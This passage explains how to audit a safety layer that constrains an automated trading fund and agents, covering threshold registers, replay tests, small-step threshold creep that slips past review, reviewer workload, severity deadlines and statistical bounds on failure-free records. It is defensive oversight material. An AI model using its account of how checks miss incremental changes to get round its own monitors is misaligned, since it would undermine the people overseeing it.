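Alongside the time spent in each mode, the record should show how many of those days ended within the mode's cap. The fund spent five of the 15 days in crisis mode but ended only two of those five within the crisis cap, so reporting only the five days would overstate the protection. Zhang's periodic review also estimates how much the safety layer's changes to trades reduced profit.

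### Threshold changes and who approved them

An owner can weaken a mode scheme just by moving a threshold, without breaking any rule. Wu and colleagues therefore keep a register of every adjustable setting, with its value and permitted range, the number of cases reviewed to set it, the reason for the choice, the approver and the date. Before a change to a rule takes effect, a program applies the new version to stored cases. Someone must review any newly blocked action, and a named person must approve any newly allowed one. The tests also include cases where the rule must fire, must not fire, or must return no decision because data are missing.

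Suppose the fund's managers want to raise the threshold for crisis mode from 1.8 to 2.2. A replay shows that the fund would then have stayed in cautious mode on day 5 and held 60% in stocks instead of 48%, and someone would have to sign off on that larger stock holding.

This test could miss a change made in several small steps. If the managers raised the threshold by 0.1 at a time, the first three increases would not affect the 15 days, and the fourth would take all of them out of crisis mode. Reviewers should therefore compare the current rules with those of a year ago as well as with the previous version.

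### Reviewer workload

Thorough records are of little use if nobody has time to read them. In one of Wu and colleagues' load tests, the program examined 674 steps and either blocked each one or passed it to a person. Only 5% of them, about 34, involved a serious safety or financial problem, so a person would have had to read about 20 cases to find each serious one. Missing forms in the test data probably inflated the total, and a hospital with complete data might have far fewer cases.

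Zhang sorts events by severity. If the safety layer changes a trade but every limit holds, the system only logs the event. Staff must find the cause within a day if the layer has to exceed a limit, and within four hours if the program that calculates safe trades fails. Day 5 would fall under the one-day deadline because the fund exceeded its cap by 23 points.

For the fund, a program could automatically replay each day. People could then examine every switch to crisis mode, every override, every mismatch and a random sample of the remaining days. Without the sample, they could not estimate how often the program misses a problem.

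### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the fund makes 12 escalations in a year and reviewers find no failures. If each escalation independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n escalations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 12, the approximation gives an upper bound of 25% and the exact formula gives 22%. The fund's year without a failure is therefore compatible with a scheme that fails more than one time in five. To lower the bound to 1%, the fund would need about 300 escalations without a failure, which would take 25 years at 12 a year.

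Even these figures assume that the escalations are independent. If the 12 came from three crises, and the four in each crisis used the same data feed under similar conditions, those four would tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the fund has only three independent results, and the exact upper bound rises to 63%.

Repeated tests have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues' program caught all 200 planted cases in which an agent relied on outdated data. If the cases were independent examples of real faults, the upper bound on the program's miss rate would be 1.5%. But the researchers derived the planted faults from the program's own checks, so the result is little evidence of how well it catches faults that the checks weren't designed to catch.
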